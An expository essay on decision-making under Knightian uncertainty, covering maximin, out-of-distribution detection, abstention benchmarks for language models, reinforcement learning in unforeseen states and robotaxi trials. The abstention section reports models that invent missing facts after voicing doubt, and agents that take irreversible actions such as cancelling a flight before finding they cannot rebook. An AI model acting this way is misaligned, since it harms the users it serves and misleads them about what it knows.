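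Critics have long complained that worst-case reasoning is absurdly timid. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) examines this complaint as it applies to governments that must regulate new technologies. He discusses a simpler rule, maximin, which compares options by their worst outcomes and ignores probabilities.

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable when the chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares little for gains above what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example that meets all three conditions. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the odds. Most people would take B. Gardiner adds that only realistic threats should count, which is sensible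 but reintroduces a rough judgment of probability.

One objection is that Rawls's conditions make maximin trivial, because anyone would give up a gain they barely care about in order to avoid a catastrophe. Sunstein accepts much of this but replies that real precautions are usually expensive. If a society faced twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability and spent whatever it took to remove one of them, it might have nothing left for hazards that are merely very bad but 90% likely. He therefore proposes comparing how much worse the worst case is with how much the chooser gives up by avoiding it. For example, he would not ban a technology that could bring $2 billion a year and at worst lose $10 million, although maximin would require a ban.

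Economists have also objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein answers that their examples assume known probabilities, such as a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, whereas maximin is meant for cases where the probabilities are unknown. He concedes that the objection has force when the probability has known limits. If the chance of losing $1 million lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, a strict follower of maximin would pay almost any sum below $1 million to remove it. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does much better here because it uses those limits. Under their rule, someone who values money at face value would pay at most 0.05% of $1 million, or $500.

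Maxmin still leaves much to the judgment of the person who applies it, as Knight's manufacturer shows. His extension would gain $200,000 if it succeeded and lose $300,000 if it failed, and his chance of success is between 56% and 86%, depending on how often badly reasoned extensions succeed. The expected result is between a loss of $20,000 and a gain of $130,000, so under maxmin he should not build. By Sunstein's comparison that looks too cautious, unless losing $300,000 would ruin him. But if he is prepared to say that badly reasoned extensions succeed at least one time in seven, his lowest chance of success rises to just above 60%, and under the same rule he should build.

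A computer can do all this arithmetic once somebody supplies the one in seven. Sunstein writes of the hardest cases that "Nothing in decision theory can specify that judgment", although he also doubts that people's intuitive judgments are much use under Knightian uncertainty. Robust methods do make the judgment easier to inspect, because the manufacturer has to state his one in seven before he decides. A partner can then challenge it, look for comparable cases and see how far it would have to move to change the decision.

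## An image classifier tested on unfamiliar pictures

A program trained to sort pictures into cats and dogs has only two labels, so it will label a picture of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog. This would do little harm if the program could detect that the picture was unfamiliar and pass it to a person. A firm could avoid much of Knight's problem in the same way, by using a learned rule for familiar decisions and the owner's judgment for new ones. But a person or a program must first separate the new cases from the familiar ones, a task engineers call out-of-distribution detection.

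When a hospital buys another scanner, the new images look a little different but show the same diseases. This is covariate shift. A picture of an aeroplane shown to a pet classifier belongs to a class the classifier has no label for. Engineers call this semantic shift, and it resembles the 00 that the roulette player had never heard of.

### House numbers that scored higher than familiar photographs

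In 1994 Christopher Bishop suggested training a separate model to estimate how probable each input is, and refusing to classify improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found that this can fail badly in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They took generative models, which learn to produce pictures like those in a collection, and trained them on small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks (CIFAR-10). They then gave the models photographs of house numbers (SVHN).

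Their score is calculated like the bits per byte that Levine and colleagues later calculated for talkie, but it divides by the number of values in a picture instead of by bytes of text. A lower score means a higher likelihood. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values. One model averaged 3.464 bits per value on CIFAR-10 photographs that it had not trained on and 2.389 on pictures of house numbers. Over a whole picture the gap is about 3,300 bits, so a threshold that accepted the dog photographs would also have accepted the house numbers.

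The same thing happened with other types of generative model, and when a model trained on pictures of clothing was tested on handwritten digits (1.833 bits for digits, against 2.958 for clothing). *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) later reported a distribution mismatch in the house-number collection, but the clothing result does not depend on that collection.

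Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to how much the pictures vary. The two collections have nearly the same average colours, but house numbers stay closer to the average. For a single pixel, the expected gap in log-likelihood between new and familiar pictures is roughly

½ × c × (variance of new pictures − variance of familiar pictures)

where c is the curvature of the model's log-likelihood at the average. The curvature is negative near a peak, and the bracket is negative because the new pictures vary less, so the gap is positive. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicts that fading a photograph towards grey makes it likelier. A picture of one plain colour needed only 0.589 bits.

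The most likely result can still be a strange one. If a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. Yet anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would suspect a different coin, because vastly more sequences have about 60 heads.

Researchers have since proposed several fixes. One compares the likelihood with how well an ordinary program compresses the picture, since almost any model gives simple pictures high likelihoods. Suppose the compressor needs 14,000 bits for a photograph of a dog and 9,000 for a house number, while the generative model needs about 10,600 and 7,300. The model saves 3,400 bits on the dog and only 1,700 on the house number, so the comparison correctly identifies the house number as the unfamiliar picture.

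Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detection requires comparing how likely a picture is under the familiar source with how likely it is under some other source. A generative model of the familiar pictures gives only the first. In their example, familiar cases follow a bell curve centred on 0, and new cases follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar cases rates −2 and +2 as equally likely. Given one familiar and one new case, it picks out the new one about 86% of the time. A wildly wrong model that treats every higher number as less likely succeeds 92% of the time, so improving the model of familiar cases can make detection worse.

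### Scores taken from the classifier

Most methods do without a separate generative model and use the classifier's own calculations. The simplest uses its confidence. The classifier gives each class k a score z, then turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Scores of 4 for dog and 1 for cat give a 95% probability of dog. If the highest probability falls below a threshold, the program flags the picture as unfamiliar.

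Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar pictures, over 60% of unfamiliar ones also passed, on average. If one picture in a thousand is unfamiliar, a system with these rates will flag at most 40 of the 100 unfamiliar pictures among 100,000, along with about 5,000 familiar ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged pictures would be unfamiliar.

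Using a classifier's confidence to detect unfamiliar pictures fails because confidence measures how clearly a picture favours one known label over the others. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if it happens to have features that separate dogs from cats. It may also give a photograph of a cat beside a dog 50% for each label, although the photograph contains nothing new.

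A second method measures distance. Just before its final step, a neural network reduces a picture to a list of numbers called features. Engineers calculate the average features μ of each class in the training data, and the matrix Σ that records how the features vary together. For a new picture with features e, the squared distance to a class is

d² = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

and the program flags the picture if even the nearest class is too far away. If the features vary independently, this means dividing each difference by the usual spread of that feature before squaring and adding. A picture that differs from the average cat by 3 on a feature with a spread of 1, and by 5 on one with a spread of 5, has a squared distance of 9 + 1, or 10.

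Distance helps only if the network has learned features that distinguish the new pictures from the familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, and the distance score ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The lender's table has the same weakness, because new applicants during a payment holiday have the same kinds of income and debts as earlier applicants, so no distance calculated from those columns would reveal that anything had changed.

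Useful features are hard to identify even when they exist. Keeping only the most informative combinations of features raised the average ranking score by more than 10 percentage points. But Li and colleagues needed examples of the new pictures to choose those combinations, and the ones that worked best for one kind of novelty lowered the score for others.

### When an ensemble agrees

The third method measures how far several models trained on the same task disagree, as Grau-Moya and colleagues' 20 networks did over unfamiliar marbles. Engineers often use this disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would reduce. The calculation uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction with probability p is

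H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a two-class prediction is 1 bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions.

If one of two models gives a 95% probability of dog and the other gives 5%, their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate prediction has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, and the difference, about 0.71 bits, measures their disagreement. The difference is zero if both models give 50%, which is sensible for a picture too blurred for more training to help. But it is also zero if both give 95%, even if the picture shows an aeroplane.

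Models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, as a hundred firms using one rule would. Li and colleagues also argue that the models disagree less as the number of cat and dog pictures grows, because they become more certain where the line between cats and dogs lies, even though they have learned nothing about aeroplanes. In an experiment with three classes, more training data made an uncertainty score of this general kind worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures.

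The argument is weaker for very flexible models. Two of them could agree on every picture of a cat or dog and still classify aeroplanes differently, however many pet pictures they trained on. That disagreement would be informative, but nothing in the training ensures that they will disagree on unfamiliar pictures.

### What training on outsiders can teach

One remedy is to add a class called "anything else" and fill it with examples, but the classifier can still miss outsiders that don't resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outsiders. It recognised bottles and cans as outsiders, because they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The attitude to new marbles that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained has the same limit.

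A related remedy trains the classifier to give low confidence on a varied set of pictures that belong to none of its classes. In one test, this helped it detect most new classes but cut its accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar classes. A hospital's program trained this way might spot a picture of the wrong organ but read images from a new scanner less accurately.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study when any method could succeed at this task, extending 2022 work by Fang and others. They use a standard definition of learnability, which requires an algorithm with enough training data to come close to the lowest possible error with high probability. They find a necessary condition for detection to be learnable and prove that no algorithm can learn it in some settings.

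Suppose familiar cases have scores spread evenly between 0 and 10, and half of all future cases will be new. The new cases might all score between 8 and 10, or they might all score between 0 and 2. Someone who knew which would flag only that range as new and be wrong about 10% of all cases, the familiar ones within it. A program trained only on familiar cases gets the same data either way. If it flags only the wrong range, its error is 60%. The lowest error it can guarantee is 20%, by flagging both ranges, and training on more familiar cases would not lower that.

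The example depends on new cases looking like familiar ones. If new cases always scored above 12, a program could learn the familiar range and flag everything outside it. Fang and colleagues likewise note that the conditions behind some of their negative results may not hold in practice. The usual definition of learnability requires one amount of training data that suffices for every problem in a class. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, let the amount depend on the problem and found that several cases that are unlearnable under the usual definition became learnable.

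The theory therefore allows for machines that detect novelty, but they need some assumption about how new cases differ as well as familiar data. Knight thought an insurer also had to judge how new cases differ before trusting a table. Training on a much wider range of pictures makes such assumptions safer, since a network that has learned about millions of objects probably has features for aeroplanes, but the improvement is slow. Even with features from the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, more than 5% of the ranking error was unavoidable for one difficult set of new classes.

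### Questions that a language model should decline

A language model can reply "I don't know", so it does not need a special label for unfamiliar cases. Engineers still use versions of the same scores. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) compares several methods, including asking a model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, and sampling ten answers and declining to respond if none has a majority. Sampling works like an ensemble and has the same weakness, because one model can make the same mistake ten times.

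*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 sets of questions to test whether models abstain, meaning they decline to give a definite answer. One question asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on false premises, have no known answer or concern events after a model's training. The share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained ranged from almost none in a medical set to nearly all in a set of known unknowns.

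Larger models did hardly any better. Two models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, although they were better at answerable questions. Their reasoning often included statements of doubt followed by a made-up version of the missing fact. A small language model classified which replies counted as abstaining, and its labels matched those of human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

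Newer models have improved on some of these questions. In *TIAR* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 55.6% to 100% of the unanswerable questions across six of the sets. Training can also help. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for abstaining when a problem lacked a necessary fact, and its abstention rate rose from 21.1% to 63.6%. But its reasoning identified the missing information in 77.8% of cases, so it often answered even after identifying what was missing. They then trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it was not. After that, a model that had identified missing information almost always abstained.

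A high abstention rate may only mean that a model is cautious. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested for this with 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research. Each question appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong answer in its place, and a model could always abstain. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average across eight models. The table shows four of these models, with the middle column calculated from the published scores.

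| Model | Abstains, right answer present | Answers correctly, right answer present | Abstains, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | about 34% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | about 44% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | about 56% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | about 58% | 2.1% |

The increases in abstention are small partly because a model that can't identify the right answer can't detect its removal either, and may have guessed or abstained in both versions. This doesn't explain all of Sol's results. Even if Sol guessed at random whenever it couldn't identify the right answer, it must have been able to identify it for more than 40% of the questions, and removing those answers hardly changed how often it abstained. Astra almost never chose a wrong answer when the right one was present, but did so about 26% of the time when the right one was removed.

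Only Astra and Fable 5.1 showed an increase that remained statistically significant after correction for testing eight models. Programs wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some options marked wrong may be right.

Events after a model's training are a closer match for Knightian novelty. *DeclineCraft* (2026) asked models about facts that depended on web pages written after their training. Without access to those pages, models denied the question's premise in 32.4% of their replies, rejecting a possibility that the question itself had raised. A single document search reduced such denials to 13.8%. The most accurate model without search scored 19.8% on these questions, although its stated training cut-off came before all the pages, so some of the new facts could be guessed.

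### Noticing too late

Unlike a wrong answer on a quiz, a mistake by a program that books flights can leave someone without a flight. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of office and travel tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair were almost identical, but one contained a reason not to proceed, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradicted each other. A model scored on a pair only if it completed the sound task and either declined the other or asked for clarification. A model that always acted or always refused would score zero, and one that chose between acting and refusing at random would score at most 25%.

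The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. Some models took an irreversible step before they noticed the problem. For example, a model asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one might cancel first, find no suitable seat, and then explain that it could not rebook. Skill at completing tasks was only weakly correlated with skill at declining them, so models released since may not have closed the gap just by becoming more capable.

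### Noticing, judging and acting

To hand over the right cases, a program must detect that something is new, determine whether it matters and select what to do next. A program can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it may detect at once that a hospital has changed its scanner. Sending all the new images to a radiologist wastes her time if the program reads them as well as the old ones. If it reads them badly, someone must still choose between repeating the scan, asking a specialist and treating the patient without waiting.

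Image tests of out-of-distribution detection measure whether a program notices that a picture comes from a different collection than its training data. They usually give credit for flagging any such picture, even one the program would have classified correctly. Li and colleagues report that a language classifier failed to flag over 90% of the examples from two unfamiliar collections. One of these collections has the same task as the training data but takes its sentences from another source, so not flagging its examples may often have been the right decision.

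Abstention tests cover more, but their designers have already done much of the judging. They removed the dog's weight because they knew that the dose depends on it, and they decided in advance that declining was correct. *EARS* (2026) similarly observes that such benchmarks usually define what is answerable within a fixed task. A model could score perfectly on them and still be unable to tell which of a hundred small changes in a market will ruin a factory extension. Gu and colleagues come closest to separating the abilities, because they report one score for noticing a gap and another for acting on it.

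The right action also depends on how harmful mistakes are. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that receives, with each question, a cue about the reward c for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds c. An owner can therefore set how cautious the model is, much as he would choose θ in robust control, but he has to know how much harm an error would do him. Abstaining can also harm the manufacturer, because he may lose customers if he leaves the factory unchanged.

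People have mostly served as checkers in these studies. Three annotators judged between 94% and 98% of a sample of Liu and colleagues' tasks to be well designed, but they did not attempt the tasks under the same conditions as the models. The 59.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how far the best model falls short of a travel agent, who may also cancel a flight too soon. Deciding whether a firm should hand unfamiliar cases to its managers would require giving managers the same cases, including some that only look unfamiliar, and comparing the cost of their mistakes with the cost of the program's.

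## A driving policy moved to another country

A self-driving car cannot always hand an unfamiliar situation to a person, because it may have less than a second to act. In January 2025 Lehman and colleagues used driving to illustrate that learned rules work badly in new situations. A driving policy is a rule that turns what the car senses into steering and braking. They wrote that it seemed "exceedingly ambitious" to train one only in the United States and use it in Britain without further training. Human drivers regularly switch between the two countries, although they find it uncomfortable.

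Adapting the American policy to driving on the left is partly simple. An engineer could flip each camera image from left to right, run the policy on the flipped image, and reverse the steering it outputs. But the writing on signs would then be backwards. Most American states also let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, and the flip would turn this into a left turn at a red light, which is illegal in Britain. London's streets are also narrow and congested, and Chan notes in *Robotaxi service debuts on London’s busy streets* that jaywalking is legal there.

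These differences are a distribution shift under almost any definition. They are less obviously Knightian, since the Highway Code sets out many of them. Lehman and colleagues use the example to introduce a wider complaint that the definitions used in reinforcement learning do not allow for situations nobody foresaw.

### Four assumptions about the world

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process that stays the same after training. A new kind of vehicle cannot appear in such a world, because no state describes it.

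The program also gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. It maximises the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is below 1. If γ is 0.99, a loss 1,000 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of its size. A car that makes ten decisions a second gets there in 100 seconds. The program would therefore accept a loss of 10,000 points at that distance in return for half a point now. With γ at 0.9999 the same loss would count for about 90% of its size, but training becomes slower. Some methods maximise the average reward instead, but they often assume ergodicity, which here rules out failures from which the program cannot recover.

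Training usually divides experience into separate episodes, such as single trips. Suppose a robot finishes each task slightly faster by running its motors hard. If every training episode begins with new motors, the wear doesn't affect later episodes, but it accumulates from day to day when the robot is put to work.

Most algorithms learn from a mixed batch of experience without dates. If cyclists were rare in the first year of the data and common in the fifth, the program misses the trend. It also cannot remember, as a person can, the kinds of mistake it made years ago and how it learned to avoid them.

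An engineer can change much of this by adding the date to each state's description, carrying wear over from one episode to the next, and raising γ. Discounting also has little to do with Knightian uncertainty in particular, because a short horizon excludes foreseeable losses as well as unforeseeable ones. The assumption of a fixed environment is harder to remove. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers keep relaxing it, but argue that each new version still requires the designer to foresee the kinds of change that may occur.

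They apply this argument to meta-learning, which trains a program on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to another. Suppose an engineer trains a car in simulated cities, half of them with traffic on the left. In an unfamiliar city, the car can detect which side the traffic keeps to and use the driving habits it learned for that side. This would help a great deal in Britain, but only because the engineer thought to include left-hand traffic. The program has learned to recognise which of its familiar tasks it faces, but its training never rewarded it for coping with a task the engineer left out. Robust training has the same gap because the designer decides how much the probabilities may vary. For example, adding noise to the camera images does not introduce a new kind of road user into the training.

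Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, make a similar complaint about programs that play games. They propose games whose rules can change without warning, so that a rook might start moving like a bishop mid-match. They distinguish near changes, such as chess with a shuffled starting position, from far ones, such as having a program trained only on chess play backgammon after perhaps five to ten demonstration games. By this standard, moving an American driving program to Britain is a near change, because the car still steers and brakes and must still avoid hitting people. A program could pass the British test and still fail at a task much less like its training.

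Human drivers also arrive with some preparation. An American who lands at Heathrow already knows that the British drive on the left and can read the signs. A fair comparison would give the program the same information. People also need practice. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026) reports that learners fail just over half of London's driving tests.

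### An unfamiliar mushroom

Lehman and colleagues doubt that more data and larger networks will be enough, and they illustrate why with a network that learns to separate edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps. If a new species has measurements similar to those of edible mushrooms, the network may give it a high probability of being safe, but a sensible forager would leave it alone.

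She could justify this with expected value. If a meal is worth 1 point and death is worth −100,000, she should eat only if the chance of poisoning is below about 1 in 100,000, and she can't be that sure about a species she has never seen. The network may still output a probability that low, because its training never penalised overconfidence about unknown species.

Even if a detector flagged the species as new, the program would still have to choose what to do. The forager risks little by refusing to eat it, unless she is starving. A car that meets something strange on a motorway has no equally safe option, since stopping in a live lane can cause a crash.

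Some precautions help against surprises that nobody has listed. An aeroplane with spare fuel can divert or circle for many different reasons, and Lehman and colleagues use this example to argue against the view that no policy is better than another under Knightian uncertainty. A car can drive more slowly and leave a longer gap. This safety margin makes every trip slower, but its benefit may never appear in training. A program that maximises its average result over anticipated cases will therefore tend to make the margin too small.

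### Keeping many strategies and letting time remove some

Lehman and colleagues find an alternative in evolution. In the late 1980s, ships carried zebra mussels from Europe to the Great Lakes in their ballast tanks. The mussels spread quickly, although their ancestors had not evolved there. According to Lehman and colleagues, evolution produces hardy species like this because it keeps generating varied ways of living, and those that fail die out over time. Each species also changes the conditions for others, creating new tests. Evolution can even change how animals learn, while engineers usually fix a program's learning algorithm in advance.

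In most machine learning, engineers collect or imagine many situations, train one policy on all of them, and put it to use. Lehman and colleagues would like programs to copy evolution more closely. They suggest training many different solutions to ordinary situations, then discarding those that fail on unusual ones. They also suggest giving competing language models text in the order people wrote it, using later text to test what the models learned from earlier text. They concede that nobody yet knows how to engineer a process as inventive as evolution.

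Surviving species make evolution look more reliable than it is. Biologists study zebra mussels because they spread, while the creatures that died in ships' ballast tanks left little trace. Even a long record of survival doesn't guarantee that a species will continue to survive. Trilobites lasted more than 200 million years before dying out, partly because of predators such as early jawed fish.

This method depends on failures, and a failure on the road can kill someone. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. A company puts 100 different driving policies on the road, withdraws each after its first fatal crash, and keeps any that reach 300 million miles without one. A policy as dangerous as a human driver has a chance of e⁻³, or about 5%, of getting that far. If all 100 are this dangerous, about 95 people will die and about five policies will reach 300 million miles by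 luck, and the company could easily mistake those five for robust policies.

Crashes in a simulator harm no one, but a simulator contains only the surprises somebody programmed into it, so the designer again has to foresee them. Lehman and colleagues suggest asking language models to invent unusual situations, but admit that training on these would still rely on anticipation.

Market economies already run this kind of trial, with bankruptcy as the penalty. It suits an investor with shares in many firms better than it suits Knight's manufacturer, who has only one factory.

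Variety has one clear advantage for a fleet of cars, because identical cars share their mistakes, as firms using the same rule would. Lehman and colleagues warn that hundreds of identical cars may all fail on the same day in the same rare weather. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled 3,900 cars in June 2026 over a software fault that could send them into closed construction zones. A mixed fleet would probably have had fewer cars with that fault, but one correction can repair a whole fleet of identical cars.

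### Robotaxis in London and Tokyo

Waymo comes closest to the case that Lehman and colleagues imagined. It runs driverless taxis in 14 American cities, as Chan reports, and wants to do the same in Britain. According to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, Waymo is mapping London's streets with safety drivers on board, rather than simply deploying its American policy there. The company had hoped to open a full service by September 2026, but the expected date is now 2027. Waymo still lacked a permit and London's transport authority had not issued its guidelines, so the delay is not evidence that the software failed.

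Waymo is also preparing in Tokyo, where drivers from the taxi firm Nihon Kotsu drove its cars to train the software, according to Engadget's *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan*. OKdiario's *Toyota y Waymo se alían para fabricar robotaxis en Japón* adds that the cars have driven themselves there since 2025 under the supervision of Nihon Kotsu's drivers. Waymo plans a driverless service for 2027 that would grow to about 100 cars, if the authorities approve and it finishes validating the technology. People drive on the left in Japan, as they do in Britain, so some of what the software learns in Tokyo may help it in London.

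The British company Wayve uses a driving system that learns from experience and does without traditional high-precision local maps, according to UA.News' *Uber launches Britain’s first autonomous taxi service in London*, which relays a report by Autocar. Wayve and Uber began carrying passengers in London in September 2026, in 15 cars with safety drivers. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service* reports that an operator briefly took control near Big Ben at a demonstration two days before the launch. On a passenger trip in Whitehall, a car stopped behind a parked vehicle, which it had apparently classified as the end of a queue, and the safety driver had to go round it.

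Neither incident is evidence about moving between countries, because Wayve is based in Britain. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars' private hire licences legally require a human driver, so the presence of safety drivers isn't a measure of the technology. Wayve plans to expand to Tokyo next, which would be a better test of transfer, though not of changing sides of the road. In Zagreb, a Croatian company already runs taxis on technology from China's Pony.ai, also with safety drivers.

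The strongest performance figures come from Waymo's home country. Waymo says that over 220 million miles up to March 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than an average human driver. But Waymo made this comparison itself, and the result may not hold in London. Averages can also hide particular weaknesses. UA.News mentions research from the University of Central Florida that found autonomous vehicles had accidents five times as often as human-driven ones in low light, such as at dawn or dusk. A better measure of transfer would be the number of safety-driver interventions per thousand miles in a new country, at the start of a trial and again later.

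Waymo's cars have had trouble even within the United States. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and another tried to pass a rolling Highway Patrol blockade. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway trips in its other American markets. A policy can do badly even on a kind of event that its designers have already identified. An incomplete list of outcomes cannot explain the construction-zone failure, because Waymo had known about such zones since at least the June recall.

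These trials mostly concern fast adaptation, or how little local driving a policy needs before it is safe enough in a new country. Lehman and colleagues' test is of transfer without retraining, or how safely an unchanged policy drives on its first day abroad. A car that needed 100 million miles to become safe in America and another million in London would fail that test, but it would have needed only 1% as much driving the second time, which may matter more to a taxi company. None of the trials described here puts an unchanged American policy on British roads, so they do not show whether Lehman and colleagues were right.

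A taxi company can take time to adapt because safety drivers catch many of the early mistakes. Knight's manufacturer has no similar period of practice before he extends his factory, so the stricter test is more relevant to him.

### A new row in the table

A program learning in a new place must still act when it first meets a state missing from its model. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a simple rule for this in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*. Their agent keeps a table of values for the states it knows. When it reaches an unknown state, it adds a row and fills it with the average of the existing values. If three known districts are worth 9, 6 and 3 points, a new one starts at 6. On arrival, the agent takes the action with the highest average value across the known states, then revises the values as it learns.

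The underlying algorithm explores by using optimistic estimates, which are at least as high as the true values. The agent tries actions that look promising and lowers its estimates if the results are worse than expected. To keep the estimates optimistic for new states, Zhu and colleagues assume that an unknown state is very probably worth no more than the average known one. They call this the homeland condition and illustrate it with a spacecraft leaving its home planet.

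They then prove a limit on regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with one that follows the best policy from the start. For S states, A actions, H steps in an episode and T episodes, and leaving out logarithms, the limit is of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

Once T is large, running four times as many episodes only about doubles the limit on total loss, so the limit on average loss per episode roughly halves. Zhu and colleagues say that this matches the best results for agents that know every state from the start. It does as T grows, but the last term, which comes from discovering states, can be large. It exceeds the first term unless the number of actions (A) is at least the number of steps times the number of states (H × S). With 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, it is about 16 times as big.

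The proof also requires a world with finitely many states, a fixed set of actions, and episodes that all restart from the same place. Every action must have some minimum chance of leading from any state to any other. For 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and a guarantee that holds with 97% probability, this minimum is about 0.46%. Braking at a red light would need at least that chance of taking the car to each possible state, including a crash, and the world could contain no more than 217 states. Under this assumption, the agent will probably have discovered everything within the first 100 episodes.

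Restarts make a big difference in the mushroom example. An agent that uses the average will eat an unknown species if eating has had good results on average. If it dies, it starts the next episode with a better estimate. The forager cannot start again, so Lehman and colleagues would advise her to be more cautious than an agent that uses the average.

Economists have studied a related problem, which is how someone should change her beliefs when she discovers a new possibility. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, who published a theory called "reverse Bayesianism" in 2013. When evidence rules out some outcomes, an ordinary Bayesian spreads their probability over the rest in proportion. In Karni and Vierø's theory, a newly discovered outcome takes its probability from the old ones in the same proportional way. For any two old outcomes A and B,

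new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B)

If the roulette player who had never heard of 00 now gives it a probability of p, each of the 37 numbers he already knew gets (1 − p)/37. The theory does not determine p. He can choose 1/38 because he sees that the pockets are the same size, but a lender who has just heard of payment holidays has no similar basis for choosing a probability.

Preserving the old proportions can also seem dangerous. An American who has never heard of left-hand traffic may think an approaching car is a thousand times more likely to keep right than left. She shouldn't keep those odds in London. A defender of the theory can answer that she has learned two things, that some countries drive on the left and that she is now in one. The theory applies only to the first, and ordinary updating handles the second.

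In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended their theory to people who suspect there are outcomes they have not thought of. The value such a person attaches to discovering something unknown depends on whether she fears surprises or looks forward to them. Zhu and colleagues' agent has no such attitude, because it gives every new state the average value. A forager could give new states a much lower value, but if it were low enough she would never try a new food.

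In both theories, the decision-maker knows when she has met something new. Zhu and colleagues' agent can identify a new state by checking whether it has a row in the table. But almost every image from a car's camera differs from all earlier ones, so someone must decide which differences count as a new state. If engineers train a program to decide, it may make the same mistakes as the picture classifiers that failed to recognise unfamiliar objects.

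## Language models put in charge of a company

Whoever runs a company must choose its goals as well as how to pursue them, whereas a self-driving car's passengers choose its destination. Since 2024, researchers have let language models make such decisions, first in simulated companies and later in small shops with real money.

### The car company game

Between February and July 2024, 344 people ran a simulated car company in an experimental game. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes the experiment, whose lead author, Hamza Mudassir, founded the firm that designed the game. The human players were students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. GPT-4o, then a leading language model from OpenAI, played the same game.

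Each round stood for a financial year and offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions. Players tried to raise their company's market value and keep their jobs for as long as possible. A virtual board dismissed anyone who missed its targets. The designers modelled the market on real American car sales data and added shocks, including a slump like that of the Covid-19 pandemic.

GPT-4o did better than the human players on almost every measure. Mwanaspoti's *Can generative AI replace your CEO?* quotes the researchers as saying that GPT-4o overtook the best student's market share and profitability "three rounds ahead". It was particularly good at designing cars that gave customers what they wanted at a low cost. TechSpot reports that human players let their own taste influence choices such as the shape of the car.

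GPT-4o kept maximising growth and profit until the slump arrived, and the board then dismissed it sooner than the students. The best students had grown more slowly and kept some room to adapt. The bank's executives made much the same mistake as GPT-4o, and the board dismissed them later than GPT-4o but sooner than the students.

Mudassir's explanation was that the model had too little information on how to react to its first pandemic. But a model released in 2024 had presumably learned from a great deal of text about Covid, and the executives had lived through it. The players had to allow for the chance that a familiar kind of event would occur in the next few rounds, rather than imagine a new kind.

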